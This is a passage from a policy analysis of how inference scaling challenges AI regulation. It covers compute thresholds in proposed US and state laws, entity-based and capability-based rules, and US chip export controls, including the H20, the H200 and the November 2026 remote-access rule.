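A government could watch for customers who use a great deal of inference, instead of scoring models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) recommends monitoring inference compute along with other inputs, such as data and new algorithms. Cloud companies are well placed to do this because they run models for customers. Earlier proposals would also have them check the identity of customers who rent chips for large training runs, much as banks check theirs. A law could require cloud companies to report any customer whose monthly inference use exceeds a very high threshold.

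Such reports would reveal somebody running a huge number of AI agents, or a company generating training data on rented chips. They wouldn't reveal a group that needs only a thousand answers that each take a lot of compute, or anyone who owns enough chips to avoid renting.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) points out that inference is harder to monitor than training. Customers who rent chips for training are few, easy to identify and committed to long jobs. Inference consists of a huge number of small requests, many of them automated, and a determined user can spread them over many accounts. Recording individual requests also intrudes on privacy far more than recording training runs does.

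Ansari's September 2026 review is the broadest assessment so far of whether rules on inference could work. It rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring how people use models, verifying what providers report and enforcing limits. Fifteen get the top rating, which requires only that at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. A mechanism can get that rating even if its technology is too unreliable for a regulator or fails when someone tries to defeat it.

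Ansari also considered who might try to defeat each mechanism, from ordinary users to developers and governments. The favourable ratings hold when the company running the model cooperates and its users have low or medium skill. None of the 20 mechanisms is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, because a hostile operator could lie about which model it is running or tamper with the checks. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards built into a model, though controls on the platform around it may survive.

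These ratings are mainly one researcher's judgement. A second rater assessed seven of the mechanisms, giving five the same rating and the other two a rating one step more pessimistic. Even so, the review gives reasonable support for inference rules aimed at commercial services in a country that can inspect them, but very little for relying on such rules in a treaty with a government that wants to cheat.

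### Moving the line

The simplest fix is to change the threshold. In October 2026 Politico published a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic wants the law to cover large developers' models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The lower threshold makes sense given what McCandlish later disclosed about the Claude models.

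David Sacks, a former adviser on AI to the Trump administration, objected that the draft "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. On 30 November he added that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs is about one-hundredth of the compute of leading models, as EconoTimes reported in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Large laboratories could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than smaller rivals.

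Sacks's figure of 10^27 for leading models is hard to reconcile with McCandlish's disclosure, at least for Anthropic. If a leading company can build most of its products with less than 10^26, a threshold near 10^27 would miss them. But Sacks is right about "eventually". If computation per dollar keeps doubling every two years, a 10^25 run that cost about $7 million in 2024 will cost less than $2 million in 2028, which plenty of start-ups can afford.

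A size condition addresses most of this objection. California lawmakers raised the revenue condition for their bill's heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million while they were considering it, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. A start-up that spends $2 million on a training run is far below that. But the lighter duties have no size condition, so a law that copied California's structure with a compute threshold of 10^25 would still require transparency reports from small firms.

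Because the size condition is based on revenue, a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no product would escape the heavier duties. How much that matters depends on the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes California's law as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. For that purpose, covering some harmless models does little damage as long as the duties stay light, but leaving out a leading laboratory loses much of the evidence.

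Others want to raise the threshold. The industry statement called for the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26, on the grounds that 10^25 would cover less capable models than the Act was meant to cover. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns of "scope creep" even at 10^26, as more developers cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues would use the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which means raising it as the frontier advances.

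A single training-compute threshold can't work for long if regulators want to watch both the leading developers and everyone who can build a model with a particular dangerous ability. Raising the threshold makes sense for watching the leaders, but regulators have to lower it to keep covering the second group, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to build such a model.

It also matters who can change the threshold. According to the Assembly's analysis, an earlier version of California's bill let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer, but lawmakers replaced that power with yearly recommendations to the legislature. Anthropic's draft bill would be even harder to adjust, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). It would override state laws on frontier AI without letting the Commerce Department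 set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the language on state laws.

### Regulating the company

An entity-based rule covers a company because of its size or spending, regardless of how much compute it used to train any one model. A Michigan bill would cover anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. A proposed Californian ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists several signs of size, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending and more than 500 employees in AI work. The list still includes a 10^26 FLOP threshold,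 and the measure also requires the company to have systems with frontier capabilities.

An entity-based rule based on company size would cover a company that trains a large model, keeps it in-house and sells a small student model. It would also apply whether the company spends its money on pretraining, reinforcement learning or inference. But it would miss a small organisation that fine-tunes somebody else's powerful model, since that organisation may spend almost nothing. Defenders of entity-based rules can answer that the most capable new models still come from rich companies. This is a good reason to put the heaviest duties on those companies, but a regulator would still need some power to deal with a dangerous model from anywhere else.

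### Testing capabilities directly

Since compute is only a stand-in for capability, regulators could test capability directly. The industry statement calls capability evaluations the best metric, but says benchmarks don't yet give legal certainty because models soon reach the top scores, new benchmarks replace old ones, and there are no standard testing methods. The statement therefore proposes capability as an optional alternative to the compute threshold. A company given that choice would presumably pick whichever measure kept its model outside the rules.

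The wording of a test can determine which models pass it. A draft of the EU's code of practice spared developers from repeating safety work on a modified model if, among other conditions, it scored no higher than the original on leading general benchmarks. The statement proposed that meeting this condition in a majority of benchmark categories should be enough. A model that became much better at software engineering, but no better at anything else, could then meet the condition.

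Someone also has to decide which models to test. Caputo expects the EU's compute threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives regulators a concrete cutoff. Without one, they rely on knowing the few companies that matter, which becomes harder if reasoning methods let many more companies build frontier models.

Test results also depend on inference compute. A model that fails a test of hacking ability with a small inference budget may pass it with a large one. Caparelli Piochi would have developers run dangerous-capability tests at the highest budget that customers will be able to use. This seems worth requiring whatever triggers regulation. It needs no new science, although for open-weight models nobody knows what the highest budget will be.

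### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute adjusted upwards for better algorithms. If a new method needs a third as many operations to reach the same performance, 10^25 FLOP with the new method counts as 3 × 10^25. AI companies adopted the idea before governments did. In the first versions of their safety frameworks, OpenAI planned to re-evaluate its models whenever effective compute more than doubled, Anthropic after every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind after every sixfold increase. All three have since revised their frameworks.

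Inside one company the measure is workable, because engineers can compare a new model with the previous one. A law would need a common baseline, and small disagreements about efficiency compound over time. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 2 to 6 each year, or 8 to 216 over three years. A run of 10^25 FLOP in 2026 would then count as anything from 8 × 10^25 to about 2 × 10^27 FLOP in 2023 terms, which ranges from below the American threshold to about 20 times the threshold. Companies know their own efficiency best, but they would have a reason to understate it.

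### Perplexity

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested a more direct measure in November 2026. They proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing adequate safeguards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that they suggested using perplexity as the measure, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

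Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For each token in a passage, the model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. Perplexity is then:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

where p is that probability. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

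The average inside the brackets is the loss that scaling laws predict from a model's size and training data. A compute threshold estimates this loss from the number of operations, while perplexity measures it directly. Perplexity therefore reflects better algorithms without a disputed efficiency factor. However, a regulator could measure it only once a model was at least partly trained.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. That would be a particular problem because compute thresholds already work badly for reasoning training. A model can get much better at solving problems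 without getting better at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity may be a good replacement for a count of pretraining compute, but it would do little to solve the problem of reasoning models.

### California's recommendations and the FRONTIER Act

California's November 2026 report recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to the governor's summary. A company couldn't avoid these standards by staying below a compute threshold, and testing during development would cover models that a company uses only internally.

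Sacks's objection is stronger here, since even the smallest developer would have to comply. The state could keep the baseline requirements light and reserve its stronger powers for a few systems. The report also recommends powers to order emergency shutdowns of dangerous models and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors. But officials would still need a way to identify the models that call for those powers, which a universal baseline doesn't provide.

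In Congress, the main rival to Anthropic's draft is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. According to Hashim, it would have outside evaluators assess companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk and, unlike Anthropic's draft, require those evaluators to be licensed. Trahan's November update adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk and sets a federal floor for AI legislation, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A floor would leave states free to adopt stricter rules, including a lower threshold.

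## How does inference scaling affect chip export controls?

US export controls on AI chips restrict hardware according to its performance and destination. They do not limit the operations used to train a model, so a company cannot avoid them by moving compute from pretraining to inference, which also requires chips. Inference scaling makes the total supply of chips more important, because a model's capability now depends partly on the compute it uses each time someone runs it. It also makes restricting access to the fastest chips and largest clusters less important, because inference can run on slower chips in scattered places.

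### What the chip rules measure

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, began restricting sales of AI chips to China in October 2022. Since October 2023 its main measure has been total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

Exporters need a licence to send China any data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, and some slower chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area. TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832. TPP therefore measures a chip's speed, while training-compute thresholds are based on the total number of operations used to train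 a model.

In May 2026 the bureau confirmed that the licence requirement also covers subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they operate, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the requirement by having the chips delivered to a branch in another country.

### Two rules that counted training operations

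The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for chips worldwide, and it also added the Bureau of Industry and Security's first control on model weights. The control applied to closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Anyone could still export weights that a developer had published. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, the rule also gave American cloud companies a new warning sign to look for: a foreign company's US subsidiary has an advanced model trained on rented chips and then receives the weights.

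This control would have had the same gap as the state laws, since it would not have restricted the export of a strong reasoning model trained with less than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the Diffusion Rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rescission also removed the control on weights.

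The Treasury's outbound investment rule, which took effect in January 2025, restricts American investment in Chinese AI companies. It prohibits investments in developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if the training data is mainly biological sequences. Investors must notify the Treasury of deals involving models above 10^23. A deal involving DeepSeek-R1, which used about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, would therefore require notification but would not be prohibited on the basis of compute alone. In December 2025 Congress wrote the investment programme into law and gave the Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to issue new regulations.

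### Why inference suits different chips

To generate a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from its memory and perform about two operations with each weight. Reading usually takes much longer than the arithmetic. For example, a model with 70 billion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so it needs about 21 milliseconds to read all the weights, but less than a tenth of a millisecond to do the arithmetic. The speed of generation is therefore limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip reads its memory, and most of the chip's arithmetic capacity goes unused.

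Training uses a chip's computing capacity better than inference does, because the chip processes thousands of tokens each time it reads the model's weights. An inference provider can process more tokens per read by answering many users at once. But a reasoning model also has to store and read a separate, growing record of its own text for each user. Long answers therefore take up memory and bandwidth that could have served other users.

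Training and inference also need different kinds of data centres. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates, so developers put them close together with very fast connections. Answers to different users don't depend on each other, and a single server with eight chips can hold many models. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) therefore argues that inference scaling reduces the need for huge single data centres. In an earlier Forethought essay, Ord wrote that governments would find it harder to track frontier models by watching the largest sites.

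Reinforcement learning is partly inference, because the model generates practice attempts to learn from. A developer could generate these attempts on scattered chips, then send them to a central cluster to train the model on them.

### The H20 and its successors

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the October 2023 rules blocked its earlier chips for that market. The company cut the chip's arithmetic speed to about 15% of the H100's, which put its total processing performance (TPP) just below 2,400, where a lower tier of controls began for chips of this kind. The rules did not limit memory speed, and the H20 reads its memory faster than the H100 does.

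| Chip | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |

For one user of the 70-billion-parameter model, an H20 could generate up to 57 tokens per second and an H100 about 48. The H20 loses this advantage when a provider serves many users at once, because on these figures its arithmetic speed becomes the bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous short requests, compared with nearly 300 for the H100. The H20 is therefore good for inference, especially for long answers, but poor for pretraining.

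In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or the speed of its connections to other chips, so the government was now restricting features that matter for inference. In July the administration said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200.

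Under a rule effective from 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews licence applications for some chip exports to China and Macau case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The rule covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which includes the H200. The text in the Federal Register requires an outside laboratory to test every shipment and the buyer to screen remote users. Exporters must also show that the total TPP they send won't exceed half of what they ship to customers in the United States, according to *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The sales also carry a 25% tariff, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

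The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's total processing performance (TPP) and a fifth more memory bandwidth. Within nine months, the administration went from blocking a chip that was mainly good for inference to considering licences for one that is good for both training and inference.

### What a shortage of chips can limit

Inference scaling strengthens the case for export controls if their aim is to limit how widely China can use advanced AI. The more inference each task takes, the fewer tasks a given stock of chips can handle, so Ord concludes that access to inference compute matters more and access to the weights matters less. A country with few chips might have an excellent model but be unable to run it for millions of workers or run millions of AI agents.

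A chip shortage can also slow model development. xAI reportedly used around 10^26 FLOP on reinforcement learning for Grok 4, about as much as on pretraining. Ord notes that performance didn't seem to improve much, and suggests that reinforcement learning may be extremely inefficient for frontier models. If so, developers will need many chips for it. Early gains can take much less compute, as they did for DeepSeek's R1-Zero.

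The opposing argument is that a few important answers need little compute. A weapons laboratory or a small team of hackers that wants only a thousand long answers could get them with older chips and small clusters, so a national compute shortage would hardly affect it.

Distillation is another way around a chip shortage, because a developer can train a model on a stronger model's output without having the chips that trained the stronger model. Microsoft trained its small phi-4 model on text generated by OpenAI's stronger GPT-4o, and Epoch AI estimates that generating the text took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining phi-4. If a Chinese developer buys answers from an American model, the compute for generating them also comes from the American company's chips. Epoch AI expects the most advanced capabilities to come from the developers that spend the most on compute, so distillation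 is more likely to help a developer catch up than take the lead.

The controls are therefore better at slowing frontier development and limiting mass use than at preventing a few dangerous uses. Even for the first two aims, they work only if they actually make chips scarce in China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up there. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, that would be about a million H100s.

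Part of their evidence is that China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times more than Taiwan reports sending. Some of that gap doesn't indicate smuggling, because China records where a server was made, Taiwan records where it shipped it, and the customs category includes ordinary servers. The average price of $350,000 to $450,000 for servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia is harder to explain without AI chips. The total is uncertain because it rests partly on private data, but smuggling on anything like this scale would weaken both arguments for the controls.

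### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November 2026 a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it wasn't allowed to buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had said in 2009, and again in 2014, that export rules did not cover providing cloud computing, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A new BIS rule narrows that exemption by regulating the chips in the data centre. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the data centre will supply a "significant" volume of compute to companies that are based, or whose parent company is based, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

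The bureau will review applications case by case. Data centres that already supplied such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on, though it exempts American companies that meet reporting requirements.

The rule doesn't distinguish training from inference. Its summary mentions only training, but in the background section the Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule covers computing power usable for "training or running" advanced models. The licence test depends on the amount of compute and the customer, regardless of use. The only exemption based on use is for training or running commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products or videos.

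"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s. For 16-bit arithmetic, common in training, that is 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second at peak speed. If a training run achieves 40% of the peak, a cluster at the threshold performs:

0.4 × 7.5 × 10^17 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP per year

The cluster would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, but only about four and a half months to train a model like DeepSeek-R1. Even at 10% of its peak performance, it could run a model with 100 billion parameters and produce about 32 million answers of 1,000 tokens every day, or 32,000 answers of a million tokens. Access just below the threshold is therefore far too little for frontier pretraining, but it is plenty for a small group working on hard problems and enough to run a fairly large chatbot.

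The way the rule adds up compute also restricts inference less than training in practice. According to Morrison Foerster, the limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked" data centres, which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. A company could perhaps rent a little less than the limit at each of several unconnected sites. Splitting a training run across those sites would be slow and difficult, but for inference the company could send different customers to different sites. The bureau might still treat the sites as linked or the arrangement as evasion, and the law firm advises companies to comment on how the rule adds up compute.

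Total processing performance (TPP) is a poor measure of inference capacity. The rule treats 700 H100s and 700 H200s as equal, although the H200s read their memory 43% faster. It also applies only to chips in the controlled performance categories, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fall outside them. A foreign data centre full of H20s may therefore not need a licence unless the Bureau of Industry and Security controls the H20 separately, as it did in April 2025.

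Two other routes seem to remain open. The rule depends on who receives the compute, so a European cloud company could run a Chinese developer's published model for its own European customers. Nanos and colleagues also say that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The House of Representatives has passed a Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl, and in December Nanos and colleagues still listed it as pending legislation.

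### The effect on Moonshot

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, is an early test of the rule. In early November it was reportedly seeking access to Nvidia chips through small European cloud companies, which American law then allowed (Hess 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). In the week of the new rule, it scrapped a $150 million deal to access Blackwell chips, a newer generation than the H100, at a data centre in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

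Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but it expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is good evidence that chips still limit how fast a leading Chinese company can develop models, even with efficient training methods. It is weaker evidence about inference, because the time between releases is a poor measure of how many people can use existing models. The 12-month figure is also a forecast from unnamed sources that assumes a complete cut-off, and Moonshot may still find a data centre that gets a licence or stays below the limit.

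Chinese laboratories may respond by training at home and running inference overseas, as the chip research firm SemiAnalysis expects, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Although the rule covers both training and inference, inference is much easier to divide among small sites or leave to foreign companies that host published models. The laboratories could then keep more of their scarce chips in China for training.
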